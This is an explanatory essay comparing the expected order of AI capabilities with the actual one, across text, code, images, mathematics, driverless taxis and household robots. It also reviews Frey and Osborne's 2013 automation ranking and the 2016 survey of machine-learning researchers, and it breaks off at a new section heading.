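# The order in which AI capabilities were expected to arrive, and why language and coding came first

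## The expected order and the order in which capabilities arrived

Before 2022, many people expected artificial intelligence (AI) to take over physical and routine work first, such as factory jobs, driving and bookkeeping. Skilled thinking, such as medicine or programming, would follow, and language and creative work would come last, if at all. The reversal came between 2020 and 2023, when programs appeared that could write fluent prose, make pictures on request and produce working code, while general-purpose robots were still laboratory projects and driverless taxis served only parts of a few cities. The reversal matters because advice about careers, training and regulation depends as much on which work machines take up first as on when they do so.

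In *DALL•E 2*, an April 2022 blog post about a new image generator, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that a decade earlier the conventional wisdom was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and then "maybe someday it could do creative work". He added that it now looked as though things would go the opposite way. Ivanov (2023), in *SAM ALTMAN*, transcribed a longer spoken version in which some cognitive labour comes before the really hard kind, such as programming, and creativity comes last or never.

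Altman had once held a similar view. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) describes his remarks at a Wall Street Journal conference in 2014, when he ran the start-up fund Y Combinator. He said that computers and humans were good at very different things. A computer doctor would be better with numbers, but no computer system was close to being good at cases that called for judgment, creativity or empathy. Back at the conference in October 2023, Altman said that creativity had turned out to be easier for AI than people thought, and admitted that ten years earlier he would not have predicted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

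These recollections have limits as evidence. The 2014 remark distinguishes calculation from judgment and does not mention robots. The later versions come from the head of a company whose products had just made the old view look wrong, and forecasters before 2022 disagreed more than Altman's "everybody" implies. Still, the expected order is specific enough to compare with what happened, and three ideas help with the comparison.

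A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Predicting well requires learning grammar, facts and the usual ways of structuring an argument, so the same network can continue a prompt as an essay, an answer or a computer program.

A task is routine if it follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Calculating a payroll is routine, and so is moving a welding gun through the same points all day. Cleaning a hotel room is dull but not routine in this sense, because nobody has managed to write out the rules for it.

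Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, while humans have had very little time to practise abstract reasoning. The paradox appears to contradict the expected order, at least for robots, although how well it predicts is a separate question.

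### When a capability counts as having arrived

A well-informed person might say that driverless taxis arrived in 2015, 2020 or 2026. All three answers are defensible because "arrived" can refer to at least three thresholds. A capability is *demonstrated* when a system has done the task once in a test, *human-level* when a system does the task as well as a typical skilled person, and *deployed* when people pay for it in ordinary use and at scale.

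Towel folding shows how far apart the thresholds can be. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a two-armed robot pick up and fold fifty previously unseen towels. It folded all of them, taking about 25 minutes per towel. This was a real demonstration, but the robot was far too slow for a commercial laundry. In a test, engineers can choose the objects, set the lighting and wait as long as they like. Human-level work also requires speed and reliability, and deployment depends on price, law and customers' patience as well.

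The three dates also don't have to fall in that sequence. A product can sell before it matches a skilled person if someone competent checks its output and mistakes do little harm. Programmers paid for code suggestions in 2022 even though many were wrong, because they could ignore the bad ones. Passengers would not accept a driverless taxi that made mistakes as often, because a driving mistake could injure them.

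### Text, code and pictures

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could write short news articles people could barely distinguish from human ones. When the company asked people whether articles of about 200 words came from GPT-3 or a human, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3's writing became less coherent over longer passages.

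The other two thresholds followed within about three years. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that the public could talk to, on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January. In 2023 Steffen Herbold and colleagues had teachers grade argumentative essays on 90 topics. The teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above those of secondary-school students. That is a fair reason to date human-level school essays to 2022 or 2023, and a poor reason to date all writing so early. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI progress, a forecaster who was otherwise impressed by the year's advances still called the writing of AI agents poor in August 2026. (An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own.)

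Code came almost as early. In June 2021 GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work, previewed Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code. In OpenAI's own test, Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt. GitHub began charging for Copilot a year after the preview. Shortly before the charges began, Altman described Copilot as helpful to coders but still very far from creating a full program, whereas DALL•E 2 could already produce a complete picture.

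AI systems took longer to progress from writing a few lines of code to writing full programs, and contest results make that progress look faster than it was. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median entrant in programming contests in early 2022, and an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems of the world university finals in September 2025. But contest problems are short and self-contained, while most paid programming is changing large systems that other people wrote. A better measure for that work is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the system succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, put the horizon of the best model of late 2025 at about five hours. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence published a prediction for 2026 in mid-January and by early March judged it clearly too conservative.

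The products changed along with the horizon. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, take a description of what the user wants, edit the files, run the tests and try again when something fails. In August 2026 they were still uneven at building whole products. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence thought that an agent with good supporting software could probably make a passable two-hour visual novel, a simple kind of story game, from a one-paragraph prompt, but not a ten-hour game at the standard of the best text adventures.

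AI image generation became prominent in 2022. OpenAI had shown the first DALL•E in January 2021, and DALL•E 2 followed in April 2022, then Midjourney and Stable Diffusion that summer. In August, a picture Jason Allen made with Midjourney won the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair. The judges were comparing it with work by people, though one prize at a state fair is a modest test of human-level art.

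The capabilities that Altman grouped together as "creative work", at the end of his sequence, arrived several years apart. OpenAI's Jukebox produced rough, noisy songs in 2020, and complete songs that a casual listener might accept came from Suno and Udio around 2024. Film was further behind. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence still found no convincing example of a coherent four-minute story film, with at least two characters, made from a single paragraph of instructions.

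### Mathematics

Mathematics seems to be an exception to the view that capabilities arrived in exactly the reverse of the expected order. It is purely cognitive work, yet machines reached a high standard in it after they could draw.

The usual test of AI's mathematical ability is the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on the problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, so "demonstrated" describes the result better than "human-level". A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold within the time limit, though all failed the sixth problem. In July 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems got a perfect 42.

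Research is harder to score because open questions have no known answers to check against. By mid-August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open conjectures and other questions, and formal proof checkers, programs that verify an argument one logical step at a time, had confirmed the results. In January, the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence had given only a 20% chance that an AI system would write, from scratch and by the end of the year, a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, the forecaster considered that prediction beaten in spirit. It was not beaten to the letter because, as several people objected, the agents could find the proofs but could not explain them well enough to write the paper. Given the order in which capabilities were expected to arrive, it is surprising that the agents could make the discoveries before they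 could explain them well.

On a strict reading, the first date could be decades earlier. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that good mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s, though the program could only search for proofs from a fixed set of axioms. Deployment is even harder to date, because there is little market for proofs and mathematicians mostly use the same general models that other subscribers use for letters and spreadsheets.

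### Driverless taxis

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car without a steering wheel. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a paid driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. But the service covered only about 50 square miles. It grew slowly for some time, chiefly because a car has to handle rare events safely when no helper could correct it in time.

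Waymo's growth was plain by 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in early September, after public rides began in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas after the same openings, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 by 20 October. The distribution of the cars matters more than these small differences. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger reproduces, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, together about half the fleet, and only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver.

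Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. For comparison, New York City alone licenses more than 13,000 yellow cabs. A service of this size is clearly deployed, but it is far from replacing human drivers.

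Using data published by California, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. That is about 357,000 a week, about 50% more than a year before. Rides for the whole quarter were 3% below the previous quarter, after Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Almost 48% of the miles driven in the quarter were without a passenger.

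According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff helped a car about four times per hundred rides, so the cars handled the great majority of trips on their own, but the service still needed the staff. Hubbard also reports 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however slight. That rate cannot be compared directly with human crash statistics, which leave out most minor bumps. Insurance claims make a fairer comparison. In 2023 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found no injury claims over 3.8 million driverless miles, a distance in which human drivers would have produced about four. The sample is small, but it supports 2023 as a reasonable date for human-level driving within the areas Waymo had mapped.

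### Robots in homes, laundries and warehouses

Sixteen years after the Berkeley towel-folding work, robots were starting to fold towels commercially. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French start-up Gobano Robotics that spent 18 hours in an industrial laundry pulling white towels from a heap and folding them. It succeeded 99.5% of the time and corrected its own mistakes. Its speed was below human-level, at 68% of a human worker's rate, but in those 18 hours it did as much folding as a person would in about twelve, which is more than most people do in a shift.

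The towels were all alike and the machine did nothing else, whereas homes are full of different things. In July 2026 Sunday Robotics reported that its home robot, Memo, folded laundry with 99% success in homes it had never seen (humanoid.guide, *Sunday declares laundry “solved”*, 2026). That is a much harder test than a single pile of towels. Even so, folding is only one of many chores, and a household robot that is good only at folding is expensive for what it does.

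Humanoid robots are meant to do the whole range of household chores, but those in paid use still rely on people for most of them. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports on 1X's robot Neo, which is on pre-order at $20,000 or $499 a month. Neo can unload a dishwasher and water plants, and it runs for four hours on a charge, but it needs help from a person who, as DeGeurin explains, steers it remotely using a virtual-reality headset. According to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X planned the first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026.

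People can also hire humanoid robots to clean their homes instead of buying them. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported on a San Francisco company's bet that humanoids could cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes, where automation had struggled before. By December, the start-up Tau Robotics was sending robots to selected applicants for $30 an hour, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). It usually sends two robots, each operated by a person at a central location with some assistance from AI, so an appointment usually occupies two workers and the cleaning still depends largely on human skill. These robots are much less autonomous than Waymo's cars, which request help four times in a hundred rides.

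Warehouses are much easier places for a machine to work. Stretch, a robot arm on a wheeled base from Boston Dynamics, unloads boxes from trailers and containers without a person steering it. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) puts the fleet's current pace at about 800,000 cases a week. Humanoid robots have done less warehouse work so far. By November 2025, Agility Robotics' Digit had moved 100,000 plastic totes at a logistics site in Georgia, which is fewer than the number of boxes the Stretch fleet now unloads in a day.

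Stretch is part of a long line of industrial robots. General Motors put the first, Unimate, to work in a New Jersey plant in 1961, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a machine. By 2024 factories around the world were using more than four and a half million industrial robots. Most repeat a fixed set of movements inside a space that engineers have arranged around them.

### The dates side by side

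| Capability | Demonstrated | Human-level | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay-quality text | 2020, GPT-3 | 2022–23 for school essays; research papers still doubtful in August 2026 (Planned Obsolescence) | From November 2022, ChatGPT |
| Working code | 2021, Codex and Copilot | 2022 for the median contest entrant, 2025 for the best; about 2025–26 for jobs lasting hours | 2022, Copilot subscriptions; 2025–26, coding agents |
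| Images and music | Music 2020, images 2021 | Images 2022, songs about 2024 | Images 2022, songs 2024 |
| Competition and research mathematics | 1996 for one open problem; 2024 for olympiad silver | 2025 for olympiad gold; more than a dozen open questions settled by August 2026 (Planned Obsolescence) | No clear date; people use general models |
| Driverless taxis | 2015, one passenger in Austin | About 2023, within mapped areas | October 2020 near Phoenix; 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro) |
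| Laundry folding and household manipulation | 2010, towels | Not yet; towels at 68% of human speed in late 2026 (DeGeurin) | Small pilots in 2026, with remote operators (Maxam) |
| Warehouse and factory robots | 1961, Unimate | By the 1970s for fixed, repetitive jobs; no date for general factory work | From the 1960s; Stretch at 800,000 cases a week in December 2026 (Robotics & Automation News) |

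### What complicates the simple story

The bottom row is the most obvious evidence against the claim that AI did everything backwards. Factory robots such as Unimate came about sixty years before ChatGPT, and clerical software is older still. The British catering firm J. Lyons was running its payroll on a computer by 1954. Routine work did go first, as expected, and people who predicted that order in 2010 were partly extrapolating from what they had already seen. One could fairly reply that Unimate and a payroll program are not AI in the sense forecasters meant, since neither learns anything. But the same ambiguity affects the forecasts, because nobody can judge whether "robots will come first" was right unless the forecaster specified which robots.

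Whether driving or language came first depends on the threshold used. Driving had the earlier public service, since people could hail a driverless taxi in October 2020 but could not chat with ChatGPT until November 2022. Language reached large-scale use much sooner. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, while Waymo took six years to put 4,000 cars on the road. If GPT-3's launch is compared with that of Waymo's public service, the two are nearly tied, since both happened in 2020. Any argument about which capability came first has to apply the same threshold to both, and popular accounts of the reversal seldom do.

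The order depends on the threshold for saying that a capability has arrived. Ranked by first demonstration, the sequence is fairly close to the expected one, with factory robots in 1961, towel folding in 2010, a driverless ride in 2015, and text, pictures and code only after that. The proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 is the exception. Ranked by human-level performance, most of the reversal appears. AI reached that level in pictures and short prose by 2022 or 2023, in driving at about the same time, and in mathematics and longer programming jobs in 2025 and 2026, but it has not yet done so in housework. Ranked by deployment, housework is again last. People who use different thresholds may therefore disagree about the order while agreeing on the facts.

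"Skilled thinking" includes both solving olympiad problems and organising events, and in 2026 AI systems were much better at the first. The same forecaster at Planned Obsolescence who recorded the perfect olympiad scores found no publicly documented case of an AI system planning a 100-guest wedding from beginning to end, including the venue, caterers, seating chart and toasts. Even a birthday party for about twenty children was doubtful. The systems seemed to have every component skill, but the forecaster thought they lacked the necessary reliability and judgment. Judgment was also on Altman's 2014 list.

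Capabilities that are easy to specify are also more likely to be given a date. The forecaster chose the milestones partly for this reason, and acknowledged that it makes them disproportionately easy for AI systems too. An olympiad has a marking scheme and a closing date, but nobody scores how well someone calms an anxious customer or runs a busy kitchen. A table of arrivals will therefore tend to overrepresent tasks that machines do well.

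## Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of 702 occupations

Most people who held the expected order never wrote it down in a checkable form. Frey and Osborne came much closer in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They gave each of 702 American occupations a probability of computerisation, and concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine-learning researcher, and both worked at the University of Oxford. The 47% became famous, but the ranking matters more for the order of arrival because it shows which jobs they expected machines to be able to do first.

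### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Economists had usually expected computers to take over only routine tasks. Frey and Osborne thought large datasets had removed this limit, since machines could now learn from examples to read handwriting or steer a car. They argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not depend on any of three human abilities. They called these abilities bottlenecks and expected machines to lack them for a long time. The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room. The second was creative intelligence, the ability to produce new and valuable ideas. The third was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

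Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations they felt confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each job's description in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what occupations involve, and judged whether the best existing equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. They gave a 1, for yes, to 37 jobs, including taxi drivers, cashiers, paralegals and fast-food cooks, and a 0, for no, to the other 33, including surgeons, plumbers, clergy and fashion designers.

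O*NET also rates how much of each ability a job demands. Screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly takes a medium level, and open-heart surgery takes a high level. Frey and Osborne chose nine of these ratings to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

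Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier to get from 70 labels to 702 probabilities. This statistical method scores an unlabelled case by its resemblance to labelled ones. Each occupation is a point in a nine-dimensional space, with one dimension for each rating. The classifier fits a smooth surface over that space, high near the jobs labelled 1 and low near the jobs labelled 0. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts the height of the surface, f, into a probability. A height of 0 gives 50%, a height of 2 gives 88% and a height of −3 gives about 5%. Far from any labelled job, the surface returns to 0, which is sensible when there are no similar jobs to compare. Because the surface can bend, an ability may matter little in one kind of job and a great deal in another.

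Nobody labelled heavy-truck drivers, but the experts had given taxi, bus and delivery drivers a 1, for automatable, and the classifier gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% probability of automation. The classifier's result could also contradict a label, because Frey and Osborne treated their labels as fallible. They had given waiters a 0, for not automatable, but the ratings for waiters resembled those of jobs labelled 1, and their final probability was 94%. Judges' law clerks were labelled 1 but came out at 41%.

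As a check, they fitted the classifier to half of the labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it scored the automatable job higher about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but not that they were correct. If the experts were wrong about fashion designers, the classifier would repeat the mistake for similar jobs.

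### Two waves and a plateau

Frey and Osborne called a job high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70% and low-risk if it was below 30%. This put 47% of US employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. They gave no firm date, only "perhaps a decade or two", but suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-probability jobs automated first.

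On that reading, computers would first replace most workers in transport and logistics, the bulk of office support staff and workers in production, along with many in sales, services and construction. Replacement would then slow during what the paper called a technological plateau, as gradual improvements in robots' perception and dexterity opened up medium-risk work such as installation and repair. A later wave would affect managers, teachers, scientists and artists, but only once engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks. Frey and Osborne expected low-paid workers with little education to lose most, and advised them to acquire creative and social skills.

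This is close to the expected order, but "robots first" would be the wrong summary, because Frey and Osborne also counted dexterity as a bottleneck. They thought it unlikely that engineers would fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two, and they contrasted homes, which are full of irregular objects, with warehouses designed for wheeled machines. That contrast has held up well. By 2026 Stretch worked on its own in warehouses, while humanoids in homes still needed remote operators.

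Manual dexterity counted for less in the ranking than in the paper's text. Low-risk jobs had a higher average originality rating than high-risk jobs (51 against 32), as one would expect, but a lower average rating for manual dexterity (22 against 36). These averages don't isolate the effect of any single ability, but they suggest that dexterity protected a job much less than originality did. The ranking put the probability of automation at 99% for hand sewers, 96% for restaurant cooks and 90% for roofers, but robots had taken over none of these occupations by 2026.

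### Seven occupations, thirteen years later

| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | What AI could do by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Hold a scripted sales conversation by voice |
| Cashiers | 97% | Charge customers automatically in a few specially equipped shops; ordinary self-checkout leaves the scanning to the customer |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | Drive freight without a person on some motorway routes, beginning in Texas in 2025 |
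| Computer programmers | 48% | Write, run and correct code in jobs lasting hours |
| Graphic designers | 8% | Produce finished pictures and layouts from a description, for a person to choose from and revise |
| Software developers (applications) | 4% | Build small programs from a description, and larger products unevenly |
| Writers and authors | 4% | Write short prose to a good standard; longer work is weaker |

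The predictions for the occupations ranked most likely to be automated hold up fairly well. Telemarketing was a good choice. Frey and Osborne also wrote that truck driving would "soon be automated", and trucks did begin to drive themselves, though it took twelve years, longer than "soon" suggests. Cashiers are harder to score. Frey and Osborne believed that self-service machines had already largely replaced them, but the United States still employed about three million in 2024.

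In the American occupational classification, a programmer mostly writes code to someone else's design, while a developer also does the designing. The two occupations differ in their ratings for originality and social skill, and Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 48% for programmers and 4% for developers. By 2026 the same coding agents were doing part of both jobs. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites Spotify as a company where developers now review AI-written code instead of writing their own.

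Frey and Osborne had partly foreseen this. They suggested that large collections of code would eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs to a person's specification, and to do it better than people. This is roughly how OpenAI trained Codex eight years later. But their nine ratings couldn't reflect this idea, because they measure what a job demands of a person and not how many recorded examples of the finished work a machine could learn from. Code, prose and pictures existed in enormous quantities, while hardly anyone had recorded the finger movements of hand sewers.

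The probabilities refer to machines doing the whole of a job, and in 2026 machines could not do the whole of any job in the table to the standard of a skilled person in every setting, so AI has not refuted the 4% for writers. The order of the ranking can be judged, though, and it was clearly wrong. AI could do much more of a writer's or a designer's work than of a restaurant cook's, but the ranking put them at opposite ends.

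### Why originality looked like protection

Frey and Osborne accepted that computers could produce novel work. They mentioned AARON, a program whose drawings had hung in galleries, and David Cope's EMI, which composed music in the style of human composers. Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, they argued that the obstacle was defining creative value. A program would need a clear statement of what makes a poem or a joke good, and people can't supply one, partly because they disagree and change their minds.

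The argument assumes that somebody has to state the values. Language models and image generators acquired a workable sense of quality from vast numbers of examples, and developers improved it by having people rate the results, without anyone writing down what makes a joke funny. Oddly, Frey and Osborne had already made this point about driving and translation, where they said data had replaced explicit rules. They even noted that a computer could make a subtle joke if it had a rich enough store of knowledge and a way to benchmark its attempts. In a 2024 experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz, which Broady and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones.

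*Creativity vs. Robots* (2015), produced with the British innovation charity Nesta, strengthened the belief that original work was hard to automate. Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne used the same kind of classifier to estimate which jobs were creative. They labelled 120 occupations, taking 59 creative ones from an official British list and adding 61 that they judged uncreative. They estimated that 21% of American jobs and 24% of British jobs were highly creative. When they compared these results with the probabilities of computerisation, none of the highly creative jobs was at high risk, and 86% of them in the United States and 87% in Britain were at low risk. They concluded that governments should help workers who lost their jobs to automation move into creative professions.

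The result follows largely from the method, so it confirms less than it appears to. The 2013 probabilities already depended on ratings for originality and fine arts, and on experts who had labelled fashion designers as safe. Bakhshi and colleagues then used the same database, including those two ratings, to identify creative work. A job with a high originality rating would therefore tend to come out as both creative and safe, whatever machines could do. Their appendix put the probability of computerisation for the translation and interpreting industry at 5.8%, although they warned readers to treat such detailed figures with caution. Machine translation was already widely used by then, and Frey and Osborne had cited it in 2013 as an example of progress.

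### What they conceded and defended in 2023

Ten years after the ranking, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They recalled rating journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low risk, and conceded that two of their three bottlenecks had weakened. They wrote that AI could now replace people in many remote social tasks and that, as a rule of thumb, any task people could do remotely was potentially automatable. They also thought AI could do creative work that recombines existing ideas. They expected telemarketers, call-centre operators and travel agents to disappear, although in 2013 they had given travel agents only a 10% chance of automation.

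Frey and Osborne kept only in-person work as part of the social bottleneck. Trust between a doctor and a patient, or between a company and its largest customers, depends on people meeting, and language models have no bodies. Later evidence fits this division fairly well. Broady and colleagues report a 2025 University of Geneva study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged about 56%. But picking the right answer on a written test can be done remotely, and is much easier than calming a frightened patient.

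They still believed that machines would not make original leaps. Their example was *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art. They argued that a system trained on impressionist paintings would not have arrived at it, and that nobody could have told the system what to optimise for. In their view, AI does best where the goal is clear, as in a game with a score. This argument is better than the one from 2013, because it explains why AI agents could settle open questions in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof. But if highly original work can still have a clear goal, the argument also undercuts the old ranking, which put mathematicians at 5% because their work is original.

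For physical work, Frey and Osborne now put more weight on the consequences of mistakes, which are harder to undo on a road than in an essay. They expected machines doing physical work to stay mostly in structured places such as warehouses and mines. Waymo's driverless taxis count against that, even though they keep to mapped areas. They also wrote that jobs involving complex perception and manipulation remained relatively safe, as they had judged in 2013. That fits their 2013 estimate for plumbers, a 35% risk of automation, but not the 89% they gave taxi drivers.

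Frey and Osborne's weakest prediction was that enlarging existing language models would add little to what machines could automate. They suspected that the models of 2023 were already near the limit of the approach, because developers had used so much of the available text and because training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million with no proven way to earn it back. Over the next three years, developers released coding agents, and AI systems earned perfect olympiad scores. Frey and Osborne had made an exception for major breakthroughs, and this progress came partly from new training methods and partly from larger models, so their prediction is hard to strictly refute, but it was a poor guide to what to expect by 2026.

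### Capability and employment

People may go on doing a job for decades after a machine is able to do it, because they are cheaper or the law requires them. A job can also disappear without a machine doing it the way a person did. Frey and Osborne gave the example of lamplighters. Cities installed electric lights, which at first only made the job easier, and later controlled them from substations, so no robot had to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Anyone who had counted how many of a lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have thought the job was safe.

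The 2013 study dealt only with capability. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, since that also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. The 47% figure was therefore not a forecast of unemployment, though people quoted it as one. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady and colleagues examined how the high-risk jobs fared.

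Broady and colleagues compared the 2013 probabilities with a newer measure of exposure, meaning how much of a job a technology could do or speed up. Microsoft researchers derived it from 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot chatbot in 2024, scoring each occupation by how much of its work people brought to Copilot and how well Copilot handled it. Broady's team could match 70 of the 40 most exposed and 40 least exposed occupations to the 2013 ranking. They then tracked official employment and wage figures from 2019 to 2024.

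| Risk in the 2013 ranking | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk jobs did best, as the ranking would suggest. But these averages count every occupation equally, regardless of its size, so a 131% rise in employment of fashion models, a small occupation, distorts the high-risk figure. Without models, the high-risk group would have lost about 6%, the same as the moderate group. Models are also an awkward case because Frey and Osborne had pointed to their high score as an early glimpse of generative AI. The wage figures look better than they are, since US consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same years.

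Changes in employment varied widely within each group. In the high-risk group, employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, 47% among switchboard operators and 33% among proofreaders. But it rose by 28% among operators of forklifts and similar vehicles, whose jobs the ranking gave a 93% probability of automation. In the low-risk group, employment fell by 16% among mathematicians and rose by 26% among management analysts.

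Exposure to Copilot predicted changes in employment even less well. Total employment grew by 4% in the most exposed occupations and fell by about 1% in the least exposed, many of which are manual. Interpreters and translators had the highest exposure score of the 70 and lost 9% of their jobs, but writers, who were nearly as exposed, gained 4%. The ranking was badly wrong about how soon AI would write well, but a writer could have learned little from that error about the chance of finding work over these five years.

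The period these results cover includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and hotels for reasons unrelated to AI, and ends before coding agents became widely useful. The 70 occupations come from the two extremes of the Copilot scores, so they exclude truck drivers, cashiers, programmers and graphic designers. Broady and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive and do not claim that automation caused any of the changes.

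Counting jobs can also miss harm to the people who hold them. Frey and Osborne compared generative AI to the arrival of Uber, when satellite navigation let people drive passengers around cities they didn't know. The number of drivers did not fall, but their hourly earnings fell by about 10% in cities that Uber entered. In early experiments with AI tools, programmers, writers and customer-service staff worked faster, and the least skilled usually gained most. An experienced copywriter might therefore keep working but face many more competitors who can do the work well enough.

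Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a correlation of 0.57 between occupations' exposure to AI and their rise in unemployment from 2022 to 2025, but the cause is uncertain. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes research in which job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers thought the timing matched rising interest rates better than the arrival of language models.

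## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Frey and Osborne ranked jobs but gave no firm dates for their automation. Three years later, a larger group of specialists estimated when AI would be able to do individual tasks, and more than half of those dates have now passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey team contacted 1,634 people and received the replies in May and June 2016.

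The survey became famous for forecasting an even chance that, within 45 years, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its 32 narrower milestones are more useful for studying the order in which capabilities were expected to arrive. They range from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and most have fairly precise descriptions.

### From answers to dates

The researchers estimated when each task would become feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible once a leading, well-funded laboratory could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it. Most of the milestones also require the machine to meet a human standard. For example, the laundry milestone requires a machine to fold clothes as well and as fast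 as the median clothing store employee.

Each researcher saw four milestones chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people judged each one. Some gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person thus supplied three points on a curve that starts near 0% and rises over time.

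Grace and colleagues filled in the rest of each curve with a gamma distribution, a family of curves defined by one number for shape and another for scale. For each person, they chose the two numbers that brought the curve closest to the three answers. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year and took the year in which the average reached 50% as their "median". This can differ from the middle person's answer, because a few sceptics who give a task almost no chance can lower the average and make the date later.

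The two ways of asking often gave different results, although they should have given the same one. People asked to name a year said AI had an even chance of writing a good school essay within seven years, while people asked for a probability gave it only a 25% chance within ten. Grace and colleagues did not know which wording produced better forecasts, so they averaged the results.

| Milestone | Combined estimate, in years from 2016 | Median year for a 50% chance, when asked for years | Median chance within ten years, when asked for probabilities |
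|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.6 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Write simple Python code | 8.2 | 10 | 50% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | 10 | 57.5% |
| Write a high-school history essay | 9.6 | 7 | 25% |
| Compose a top-40 song | 11.4 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 | 10 | 30% |
| Write a bestseller | 33 | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 | 35 | 5% |
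| Prove publishable theorems | 43.4 | 50 | 5% |

The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for university students in North America. For the theorem task, the system had to routinely think of and prove theorems good enough for top journals, without help.

### What the researchers expected to come first

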